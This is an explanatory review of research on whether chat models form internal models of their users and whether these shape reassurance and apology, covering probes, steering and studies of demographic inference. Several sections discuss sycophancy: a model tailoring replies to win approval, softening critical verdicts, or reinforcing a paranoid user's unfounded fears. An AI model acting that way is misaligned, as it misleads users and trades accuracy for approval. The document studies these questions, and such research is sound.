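# What chat models represent about their users, and whether it shapes reassurance and apology

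## How a chat model can carry information about its user

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers have trained to continue text. People reveal things about themselves as they type, such as their approximate age, how much schooling they have had, what they know about the subject and whether they are upset. Researchers look for traces of this information in the numbers the network computes while it processes the conversation, and they call these traces a user model. They also want to know whether the chatbot's replies depend on the user model. Chatbots often reassure people and apologise to them, and either habit might depend on the user model or might appear in much the same form for everyone.

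A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro, although the user has not named a country or a second currency. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, offer two reasons to think that the model has inferred something about the user. Its behaviour is consistent across questions, since it answers a question about "the capital" with Paris. The behaviour also varies with the evidence, since a user who had mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo would get answers suited to Japan. Neither reason rules out a simpler explanation, because "Eiffel Tower" and "euro" appear together in many texts, and an association between the words would produce the same answer without any inference about the user. Distinguishing the two explanations requires looking inside the network.

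### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information only from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the vector at "rate" can take information from the vector at "Eiffel" before it. A multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately.

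The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. Most of the research on user models concerns activations in one place, the residual stream, which is the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum. With some technical scaling left out, it is:

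new vector = old vector + attention output + perceptron output

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless a later addition cancels it. A hint of the user's nationality in the third word of a message can therefore reach the layers that determine the wording of the reply.

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. Each run uses only the parameters, which training has fixed, and the text so far. The network itself therefore stores no record of the user. It has to compute any information about them from the conversation and any instructions or notes the chatbot's operator has supplied.

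A single number in the residual stream rarely represents a single property. Many researchers assume that a property such as "the user is elderly" corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, and that how far an activation extends along this direction measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. The assumption matters because the most common tools for finding and editing a user model work with directions.

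### Why predicting text favours a guess about the writer

A language model may learn to keep track of people without being programmed to do so. It could learn this during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of human writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes this argument using an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single, unnamed author. One third of the authors believe a set of statements A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other.

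A predictor can make better predictions by working out who is writing. Suppose that the two sets are the same size and share no statements, and that authors pick at random from what they believe. Across the whole encyclopedia, the next statement comes from A half the time. If an article opens with a statement from A, no B author could have written it, and an author who believes everything would have opened this way only half the time. The odds are therefore two to one that the writer is an A author, and the chance that the next statement also comes from A rises to five in six. After five A statements in a row, it is about 98 per cent. A predictor that ignores authorship would still put the chance at one half, so its predictions would be less accurate.

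Training pushes a network towards better predictions, and so towards any internal quantity that helps to make them. Andreas concludes from this that a language model sometimes forms approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then influence what it generates. In this literature, "inference" means only that the activations vary with the likely writer and the output varies with the activations. The encyclopedia example gives a reason to expect such representations, but it cannot show how detailed they are in a network trained on real prose, whose authors do not fall into three types.

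The same argument applies to conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a web forum thread means simulating its participants, with their goals, personalities and writing styles. To the network, a chat is another such transcript, with turns alternating between a user and an assistant. The difference is that the network writes the assistant's turns, while the evidence about the user is in the user's turns. That evidence still helps, because how people answer depends on whom they are answering. For example, a good explanation of gravity for an eight-year-old would not suit a postgraduate in physics.

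That last example comes from *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post that brought the privacy and safety concerns to a wider audience. The post argues that a network has to capture something about a text's author, who is often unknown, to predict the text well, and that every message a user types adds to the evidence. It starts with demographics because they are easier to check, but it is more concerned with beliefs, personality, credulity and trust, which would matter more to a system trying to deceive someone. It also questions whether what holds for authors holds for users. Chatbot training probably gives the current user a special role, so the network may draw different conclusions from a user's message than from the same words in an essay.

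### What counts as a user model

The phrase had entered the discussion a year earlier, in Viégas and Wattenberg's *The System Model and the User Model* (2023). The paper starts with a ChatGPT conversation in Portuguese, a language in which speakers usually have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used masculine forms while the user asked for help with an outfit for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that a gender feature inside the network had flipped, and that English conversations involve the same feature, though it doesn't show in the grammar. They proposed that chatbots should display such features to the user, much as a car displays its fuel level.

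They conceded that the anecdote proved little, because word statistics could produce the switch even in a program that only looked up which words tend to follow which. They had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. Their essay mattered because it used a grammatical oddity to propose something that others could look for.

A user model, in the sense developed in later work, is information in a language model's activations that represents a trait or state of the user and is available to shape the reply. The language model is the whole network, and the user model is something the network may contain. Choi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the information must track the trait or state and also help cause the replies. The looser definition has the advantage of leaving the causal question to experiment.

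Neither definition requires the information to be accurate. A network may carry the information that a user is a man when she is a woman, and its replies will then suit a man. Choi and colleagues therefore compare what they extract with the model's revealed belief, which is what its replies imply about the user, whether or not it is true. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, the reply implies that the person lives in or near Tokyo.

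A user model might hold traits that change slowly or not at all. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) studied four: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users seldom state these outright, so a network would have to infer them from vocabulary, topics and asides. A user model might also hold states that vary with the topic or the moment. A surgeon may be a novice at tax law, an opinion may surface only when its subject comes up, and a mood can change between messages. Viégas and Wattenberg had already considered more than plain facts about the user. They wondered whether a programming assistant would estimate the programmer's skill, and whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told a user "You have not been a good user", held some judgement of that person. They distinguished user models from "theory of mind", the ability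 to work out what others think and feel, because much of a user model may be as mundane as an age or a country.

Reassurance is a response to worry, and apology is a response to displeasure. Both are temporary states, unlike a user's age, so finding that a network represents age is weak evidence about whether it represents distress.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

Some methods only read the activations, while others change them and observe the output. Four of these methods are common in work on user models.

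A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To build one for age, a researcher collects conversations with users of known age, runs each through the network, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and fits a weight for every number in the vector. The weighted sum then predicts the age group of users who were not in the training data. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the network uses it, and it may reflect only the words the user typed. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, since the network could encode age in a form that a weighted sum misses.

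Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. A researcher might average the activations from conversations with older users, subtract the average for younger users, and add the difference, multiplied by some strength, to the residual stream of a new conversation. If the replies then suit an older reader, the direction can influence the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because the added vector may shift several properties at once or work through a route the network would not normally use, and a direction that works in one setting may do little in another.

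In ablation, the researcher removes a direction or a component from the activations to test whether the behaviour depends on it. For a direction *w* and an activation *h*, the edited activation is *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*, which removes the part of *h* along *w* and keeps the rest. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* points along the first coordinate, the result is (0, 4). If the reply changes after the edit, this suggests that the network was relying on what was removed, provided the edit did not damage other information too. An unchanged reply is less conclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

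Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to find which part carries an effect. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, one placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and one placing the Colosseum in Rome. The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that one activation was enough to change the answer. The same procedure can copy an activation from a beginner's conversation into an expert's. Each result applies only to the layer, position and pair of prompts tested, so a proper study covers many of them.

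### From approval to reassurance and apology

Pretraining produces a network that will continue any text. Developers then train it further on dialogues so that it behaves as an assistant. A central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score sample replies, a second network usually learns to predict their scores, and the chatbot's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. This procedure doesn't explicitly require a user model, but Choi and colleagues expect it to encourage one, because a network that can tailor its replies to the person judging them can earn higher scores. The same skill would help it to win approval for replies that only look good. As a rule of thumb for telling the two apart, they suggest that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. However, they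 base their expectation on incentives, and if raters mostly like the same things, one warm manner will please nearly all of them without any tailoring.

In this report, reassurance is wording that tells users a fear is unlikely to come true, a feeling is normal, or their work or conduct is good enough. Apology is wording in which the chatbot expresses regret or accepts blame, often after a user objects, whether or not it then changes its answer. Both definitions describe only the text and leave open what produced it. Either behaviour can be appropriate, as when a symptom is harmless or the chatbot has made a mistake. When the facts do not support them, they begin to overlap with sycophancy, which is agreeing with, praising or validating a user at the expense of accuracy.

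A user writes that a mole has changed shape and that they have not slept for two nights. The chatbot replies that most such changes are harmless and that anyone would be anxious. To show that this reassurance comes from a model of the user, a researcher has to answer four questions in order. Can the user's fear be decoded from the network's activations? If so, does the network represent a frightened person, or only the presence of words like "not slept"? If it represents a frightened person, does that representation affect the reply, so that editing it would make the reply more or less soothing? And if it does, is the effect aimed at winning the user's approval?

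Each claim in the chain depends on the earlier ones, but establishing one does not establish any that follow. Probes test whether information about the user can be decoded from the model. Carefully matched wording is needed to check that this information is about the person and not only their words, and steering, ablation and patching test whether it affects the reply. Whether the reply is aimed at pleasing the user is the hardest to establish. A model might soften its answer because gentle replies tend to follow frightened messages in human writing, or because training has tuned it to produce whatever a frightened user will reward. Strengthening or weakening the representation of fear could change the reply in the same way in both cases. Separating them requires other evidence, such as whether the model also represents what this particular user would like to hear, and whether the reply follows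 that when the facts point the other way.

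## Three explanations of why a chatbot reassures or apologises

The chatbot tells the user with the changed mole that most such changes are harmless. On the strategic explanation, the network has estimated what this person wants to hear and says it to win their approval. On the responsive explanation, the network represents the person's fear and reacts as people in its training text react to someone frightened, without estimating what will earn approval. On the template explanation, it produces a comforting reply that suits nearly everyone who asks about a symptom, without using any model of this user.

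Under all three explanations, the reply may result from human approval, because developers train chatbots on human ratings. The explanations differ on what the trained network computes as it writes. A network may use a phrase because raters approved of it during training, even if it doesn't estimate anyone's approval when it uses the phrase. Similarly, a call centre may adopt a script because customers liked it, and an employee can then read it out without thinking about the customer.

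### Reassurance as a way to win approval

The case for the strategic explanation starts with Choi and colleagues' view that training on ratings gives a model an incentive to tailor its replies. They add that a model that infers a user's beliefs may put agreement ahead of accuracy. For example, it could infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears. Such a user may prefer to hear that the threat is real, so a chatbot that sought approval might well withhold reassurance.

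Choi and colleagues do not claim that everyday reassurance or apology works this way. Their experiments use a trained decoder to read traits such as gender and country from the activations. The claim that a chatbot also uses its user model to gain approval needs separate evidence.

In the 1960s the psychologist Edward Jones described ingratiation, in which people try to gain someone's approval by flattering them or shifting towards their opinions. This often works only if they conceal the adjustment. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They measure sycophancy as the difference between how a model judges some conduct when a third party is responsible and how it responds when the user is.

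Training on approval would favour tailoring if users' tastes vary and the chatbot has good evidence about them. Otherwise, it would favour a template. Suppose that 70 per cent of users approve only of a soothing reply and 30 per cent only of a blunt one. A chatbot that soothes everyone wins approval 70 per cent of the time. If it can identify either kind of user correctly nine times in ten, tailoring raises the figure to 90 per cent. Now suppose that 95 per cent want soothing. With the same accuracy, about two-thirds of the users it classes as wanting bluntness actually want soothing, so it would win more approval by soothing everyone.

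The person who rates a reply during training also may not be the person who wrote the message. Such a rater rewards whatever looks suitable for a stranger. This could teach a network to produce replies that satisfy onlookers but may not please the user.

### What makes a reply strategic

A reply can please someone without aiming to please them. To count as strategic, it has to meet three conditions:

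1. The reply depends on what the network represents about this user.
2. That dependence runs through the reply's expected effect on the user's approval.
3. The reply changes when a different reply would win approval.

None of these requires awareness or a wish to be liked. They concern what information the network uses and how it uses it.

A responsive reply also depends on a representation of the user, so an approval-seeking reply differs mainly in the requirement about expected approval. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a definition of intention, based on the reasons for a choice, that researchers can test through behaviour and apply to language models. To intend an outcome, an agent must be able to influence it through its decision, and the outcome must influence the agent's utility, which is the quantity its choices serve to increase. A chatbot's wording clearly influences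 whether the user approves, but it is much less clear that approval still affects the choice of words after training ends.

The requirement that the reply must change has a counterpart in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world. For reassurance, the requirement has to be narrower. If developers retrained a chatbot with raters who detested sympathy, its stock sympathetic phrases would disappear too, so even a template would pass a test that allowed retraining. The third condition therefore applies to a network whose parameters stay fixed, and the change has to come from something in the conversation.

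Even then, it is a weak test to see whether a chatbot becomes blunter when a user calls sympathy patronising. People in ordinary writing also become blunter with someone who says this, so a responsive network would do the same. A better test would use a case where the usual human reaction differs from the reply that wins approval. For example, a frightened user might have thanked the chatbot for every alarming answer and dismissed every calming one, without asking for either. A network that reacts to fear would still tend to calm this user, while one that seeks approval would give another alarming answer.

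Formal models of politeness draw a similar distinction. As *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) explains, these models treat a polite speaker as balancing accuracy, the listener's feelings and the speaker's own image as kind and honest. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits one such model to the answers that language models give in a polite-speech task. In simplified form, the value of an utterance *u* is:

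value of *u* = *a* × information + *b* × listener's feelings + *c* × speaker's image

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each consideration counts. The image term is the log probability that a listener who hears *u* will infer a particular balance of informativeness and kindness in the speaker. Comfort that comes from the feelings term is closer to the responsive explanation, while comfort from the image term is closer to the strategic one. A good fit shows only that the answers follow a pattern such a speaker would produce, and a network with well-chosen stock phrases could produce the same pattern without weighing anything.

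### Reacting to the user without seeking approval

A paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, comes closest to stating the responsive explanation in full. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about predicting text from a writer's beliefs to a writer's emotions, since a frustrated customer and a satisfied one word their messages differently. Developers cannot specify how a chatbot should behave in every situation, so the network falls back on what it has learned about people.

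If a chatbot responds to a worried user by reusing general representations of emotion, those representations should not be specific to conversations between a user and an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotions of a user and an assistant in much the same way as those of two characters called Person 1 and Person 2, as this explanation predicts. This finding does not rule out approval-seeking, because training on ratings could have added a step that turns a general representation of fear into an estimate of what the frightened person will reward.

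Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, suggest why a responsive network might comfort people too much. People who ask a friend "did I mess up?" often want comfort, and a network trained on human conversation may carry that expectation over to its users. The researchers asked models to state their assumptions about people who posted personal dilemmas, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers.

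Crowdworkers then judged what kind of support the same questions called for. On 48 statements written to seek reassurance indirectly, 94 per cent of their answers named emotional support or encouragement when a person was asking another person, compared with 58 per cent when a person was asking an AI system. On 50 posts about personal conflicts, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent. When the models were asked to score how far users were seeking validation, on a scale from 0 to 1, their average scores were above 0.72.

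This gap is only weak evidence against the strategic explanation, under which a network tuned to the wishes of AI users should have learned that they want less comfort. The crowdworkers in the AI condition imagined asking the question themselves and said what they would expect, while those in the human condition said what someone else was seeking. People may also expect information from a chatbot and still rate the comforting reply higher, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that stated expectations may differ from actual preferences. They also found that steering along directions linked to these assumptions changed how much the replies validated the user. Both the strategic and the responsive explanations predict this effect, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the directions may partly capture features of the language.

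*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) gives evidence that a model can assume users want validation without being more sycophantic. The experiment used copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, trained on synthetic documents that covered the same tasks but attributed different motives to people who use AI. One copy's documents described users as mostly wanting to exploit others. On 300 requests for advice, this copy was more inclined than the other copies to assume that users wanted validation instead of objectivity, yet its replies scored lowest for sycophancy on all three measures. Its descriptions of users referred to manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining advantage in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent or less for the other models.

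A chatbot that sought approval and assumed its users wanted validation would presumably have validated them. Withholding validation fits the responsive explanation better, since people seldom comfort someone they suspect of manipulating them. But the same training made the model less trusting in general and lowered its alignment scores, so its replies may have become colder for reasons unrelated to the individual user.

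### A form that suits almost everyone

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, raise the possibility that a reply may seem empathic because training instilled a template for responding, and not because the network has a robust representation of the user's feelings. They infer this from earlier research, which found that models trained with RLHF lean towards positive emotional content and handle negative emotions less well. They offer it as a reason to look inside the network, and do not claim to have shown it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about the form of empathic replies. It found that most such replies from six models follow much the same sequence of moves.

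This explanation is appealing because it doesn't require the network to infer anything about the user. Even the network's activity just before a reply can look similar across very different messages. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight messages, from a report of chest pains to a remark about 3,000-year-old honey, and in every case a representation of loving concern grew stronger just before the assistant began to answer.

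Stock apologies may also help keep users engaged, even though they are impersonal. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of how students used ChatGPT, formulas such as "my apologies" were the strongest positive predictor of continued engagement, while statements about the chatbot's limits and plainly wrong answers predicted disengagement. This is a correlation, and students who stay longer also give the chatbot more occasions to apologise.

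### Why variation between users does not refute a template

The template explanation can hold even when a chatbot treats two people differently. A program could open with a sentence of comfort whenever a message contains "scared" or "worried", and with an apology whenever it contains "that's wrong". It would give different users different replies without representing any of the users. A template can also have slots that the network fills with details from the message. Gueorguieva and colleagues similarly say that their findings do not reduce chatbots to an automated voicemail, because the replies often refer back to what the person wrote.

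The main experiment by Li and colleagues shows how hard variation is to interpret. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each of seven models first commented on the narrator's actions, then received the same post as a message from a user. In the second stage, the models left out between 27.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 per cent (Llama-3.3-70B) of the critical judgements they had made in the first. They rarely added new ones.

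A strategic chatbot would soften its verdict because criticism loses approval. A responsive one would soften it because people are gentler about someone's faults when speaking to that person. The template explanation requires only that a first-person account of a conflict triggers a supportive form of reply, and a request to comment on a narrator triggers a critical one. The two prompts differed in their instructions as well as in who was being judged. The first explicitly asked for comment and the second contained only the post, so some models may have left out a verdict because they weren't asked for one.

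Two tests can help show what selects the form. The first keeps the words and changes whose state they describe. "I have not slept for two nights" might be the user's own complaint, or a character's line in a novel that the user wants checked for medical accuracy. A template triggered by the words would offer comfort in both cases. The second test keeps the state and changes the words. Someone who mentions having written letters to their children, just in case, is probably frightened, but a template that depends on explicit words for fear would miss it.

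However, a cue can be more abstract than a word, and a sufficiently abstract cue becomes a user model. Suppose that whatever selects the comforting form responds to fear in many wordings, but not when the fear belongs to a fictional character. It then represents something about the user, and the explanation is responsive even if every phrase in the reply is stock. Whether the wording is uniform or varied therefore doesn't settle whether the template explanation is correct.

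### Different explanations within one reply

Reassurance and apology may have different explanations, and so may different parts of the same reply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had challenged an answer. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59 per cent of those the model kept its original claim. The researchers treated apology separately from whether the model kept its claim because an apology may repair the relationship without conceding anything.

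A reply of this kind might begin with an apology that a complaint triggers automatically, then defend the answer because the network represents the user as mistaken. In the reply about the mole, "anyone would be anxious" could be a stock phrase, while the emphasis on harmless possibilities over dangerous ones could depend on how frightened the user seems. A study that gives each reply one score for warmth or sycophancy would combine these parts. The balance between these causes may also differ between chatbots. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent.

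The explanations differ on four key questions. The strategic and responsive explanations make similar predictions about whether a user model exists and whether editing it changes the reply. Telling them apart therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change and on what training with human approval adds.

| Crux | Strategic | Responsive | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network represent more about the user than the wording gives away? | Yes, including what this user is likely to approve of | Yes, including the user's state, but it needs no estimate of approval | It need not, and any such representation has no effect on these behaviours |
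| What happens if a researcher edits the user model and leaves the message alone? | The reply shifts towards whatever the edited user would approve of, even if that is less comforting | The reply shifts to suit the edited state, whether or not the user would reward it | Reassurance and apology stay the same, provided the edit does not disturb the cues |
| How do reassurance and apology vary with the user? | They follow the user's tastes and fade for people who dislike them | They follow the user's state, such as fear or annoyance, even when the wording is matched | They follow cues in the message, whoever sends it |
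| What does training on approval instil? | A way of estimating what each user will approve of and acting on it | Stronger or weaker versions of reactions already learned from human text | A few forms that most raters like, and cues for when to use them |

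## Do models represent age, gender, education and status, or only the words that signal them?

The strategic and responsive explanations both require the network to represent something about the person beyond the words they typed. Most experiments on this concern age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which researchers can label more easily than mood. Early probes were accurate enough to seem conclusive, but later work suggests that the vocabulary of the test conversations could account for most of that accuracy.

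### Probes trained on role-played users

The first systematic evidence came from the 2024 paper *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Conversations with users of known traits were scarce, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users, each belonging to one category of a trait. The age categories were child, adolescent, adult and older adult, and the gender categories were female and male. Education was divided into some schooling, high school, and college and beyond, and socioeconomic status into lower, middle and upper. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait. The researchers ran them through Llama-2-Chat-13B, a small model by current standards, and trained linear probes to predict the user's category from the model's activations.

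The researchers trained two sets of probes to classify users by age, gender, education and status. Reading probes used the model's activations after an added question about the user, and they picked the right category in 94 to 98 per cent of test conversations. Control probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message and were right in 91 to 96 per cent. Guessing would have been right about 25 per cent of the time for age, 50 per cent for gender and 33 per cent each for education and status. The researchers also used the control probes to steer the model's replies.

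Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open chatbots and again found that a linear probe could separate the groups. They removed the non-binary category from the original dataset, partly because the generated conversations confused non-binary gender with sexual orientation. When a language model plays a user of a given type, it writes what it associates with that type, so a probe trained on those conversations may learn the association instead of anything about users.

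Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two members of the team, had already raised the rival explanation in a public talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. They used the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which leads the probe for socioeconomic status to classify the user as wealthy. The probe may be responding to the user's ownership of an expensive car, or merely to the word "Rolls-Royce".

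To find out, they filled two sentences with car brands in order of price, from Kia to Rolls-Royce. In one the user has the car, and in the other "George told me his friend has" it. A probe that responds only to the brand should rate the user as richer as the price rises in both sentences, while one that tracks the user should largely ignore the friend's car. They also tried a version in which the car belongs to the user's father. In that case, an accurate estimate of the user's wealth should still rise somewhat with the car's price, because people with rich fathers are more likely to be rich.

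Viégas and Wattenberg took the results as support for a user model. They did not report a wording floor, the score a classifier would reach on the same sentences using only the text. A classifier that adds up a score for each word would struggle with their test, since it would give "Rolls-Royce" the same weight whoever owned the car. But the test covers only one trait and one kind of possession, and the published accuracies came from whole conversations in which role-played users could give any number of hints.

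### How far the wording alone goes

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed the missing comparison for those conversations in October 2026. The method places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that anyone could reach from a restricted description of the input, which leaves out whatever the network is supposed to have worked out for itself. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. For a numerical target, such as a city's latitude, both are shares of the target's variance:

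floor = 1 − (average variance left once the restricted description is known) / (total variance)

ceiling = 1 − (average variance left once the full input is known) / (total variance)

The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score *U* is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A *U* of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description, and a *U* of 1 means it recovers everything the input supports. For categorical targets such as gender, *U* uses accuracy instead of the share of variance.

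For the role-played users, the restricted description was a tally of the words, pairs of adjacent words and short runs of characters in each conversation, with common ones given less weight. Garg trained ordinary classifiers on the tallies from 80 per cent of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The classifiers included no pretrained language model, so they could learn how women or pensioners write only from the training conversations. A linear classifier did best for every trait.

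| Trait | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe falls below the floor itself. For gender, with the ceiling set to 1, the reading probe's normalised score is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or 0.25. Garg gets 0.27 from the unrounded figures. This score is sensitive to small errors in the floor, because the floor is only 0.08 below the ceiling. If the true floor were at the bottom of its interval, the score would be about 0.45, and if it were at the top, zero. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison between probe and floor.

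The ceiling is set to 1 for convenience, because nobody knows how well an ideal reader could do on these conversations. If the true ceiling is lower, the probes recovered a larger share of the gap between the floor and the ceiling than calculated. A better text classifier would raise the floor and reduce that share.

The cues are in what the role-played users write. A classifier that saw only the users' turns reached 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as one that saw the whole conversation. Part of what it learned was the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy dropped to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.)

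The same method upheld other well-known probe results, so it does not discredit every probe. In one case, researchers had trained probes to detect true statements using sentences that compare the sizes of numbers, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. A classifier that learned from the wording of the number sentences scored 0.49 on the translations, which is chance level, while the probes scored 0.97. The probes had therefore picked up something other than vocabulary shared by the two sets.

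Garg notes that the accuracies can't establish that the network has a user model, because the role-played conversations were written to display each trait, but that they don't show it lacks one either. The user's words are nearly all the evidence the network has, so a real inference about the person would draw on the same cues as the word tally. In conversations full of obvious cues, a probe could therefore reach 96 per cent whether the network has a rich model of the user or none.

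Garg suggests testing on data in which the wording does not cue the trait. Taken strictly, that would leave the network nothing to infer the trait from. A more workable test would use cues that a classifier could not have learned to interpret from the probe's training data, as the translations do.

The 2025 extension contains something close to such a test. Chen and colleagues trained probes on role-played conversations and applied them, without further training, to Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. The probes were 89.5 per cent accurate. The Reddit users were not performing a gender for a researcher, which removes the main objection to the role-played data. But Chen and colleagues reported no wording floor for this test, and a word tally trained on role-played users might also do well on Reddit, because men and women differ in topics and phrasing there too. Garg's figure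 of 0.76 for gender across the two role-playing models suggests that wording would not explain all of the probes' accuracy, but this is a guess until someone runs the tally on the Reddit comments.

### From plain statements to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, came closer to testing whether probes detect more than wording. They trained probes only on messages in which users explicitly stated their gender, race and class, then tested them on messages that gave only a name, a job or a preference. Training on statements such as "I'm a woman" gives a probe no examples linking "plumber" to a gender, race or class.

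They built 2,500 such messages for four open models with between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters, and translated a quarter of all their prompts into ten other languages. Each message also mentioned someone else with different traits. For example, a user might describe herself as a poor White woman with a rich neighbour. They did this to stop the probes from responding to "rich" regardless of whom it described. The probes still did well in a further check that used messages like one from a pregnant user about a poor Black man who gave up his seat.

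The probes transferred well to names. In Magistral, a French model, they separated men's from women's first names with a score of 0.989, and surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans with a score of 0.984. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random name from one group above a random name from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. In the three larger models, the probe's gender readings for 50 occupations had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.87 with the actual share of women in each job.

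The probes were less accurate for class. Their class scores had a correlation of 0.70 with hourly wages in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, but only 0.43 in Magistral and 0.40 in Qwen3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the probes with a survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. For pairs of items that the Americans had rated differently, they checked whether the model put them in the same order. On class, GPT-OSS's order matched the Americans' for 89 per cent of pairs of vehicles, but only 53 per cent for music and 51 per cent for clothes, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

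Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not report how well a classifier could do from wording alone. A word tally trained on their explicit statements would probably score close to chance on jobs and perhaps a little above chance on first names, where endings such as "-a" carry some information. Garg's objection therefore applies much less to this study than to the dashboard study.

The probes could still be detecting the associations of words rather than a representation of the user. Earlier work had found gender and class associations in word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector and do not represent users. If the vector for "nanny" is associated with women, a gender probe may respond to it even if the network represents nothing about the speaker's gender. The researchers showed that their probes could tell a user from a neighbour when the traits were stated explicitly, but their tests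 of jobs and preferences used only first-person messages. They did not test "my neighbour is a nanny", which should shift the probe's reading only if it tracks the word rather than the user.

The evidence from training data fits either account. In OLMo, a model whose training text is public, the gender that the probe read from an occupation correlated at 0.80 with the share of women among people described as doing that job in the text. The model could use this pattern to infer the speaker's gender, or the pattern could just be part of how it represents the occupation word.

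In a test of recommendations, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 had to choose between two jobs for a user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. When the user asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to choose in more than 98 per cent of cases. When a stored note gave only the user's sport, GPT-5 did choose, and it picked the male-stereotyped job in 82.7 per cent of cases for sports associated with men and 62.5 per cent for sports associated with women.

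The difference is large, and it matters for fairness whatever the cause. But it is weaker evidence that the model represents the user's gender. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-5's activations, so the researchers could not check whether the sport influenced the job through a representation of gender. A direct association in the training text between, say, boxing and engineering could have produced the same answers.

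### Changing one feature of a message

*What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested which features of a message affect the probes. Its author took 48 neutral messages about everyday matters such as cooking and travel, and made 520 pairs whose two versions differed in one respect, such as an emoji, slang, more complex grammar or a mention of price. The author then measured how much each edit changed the output of probes modelled on those in the dashboard study, mainly in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

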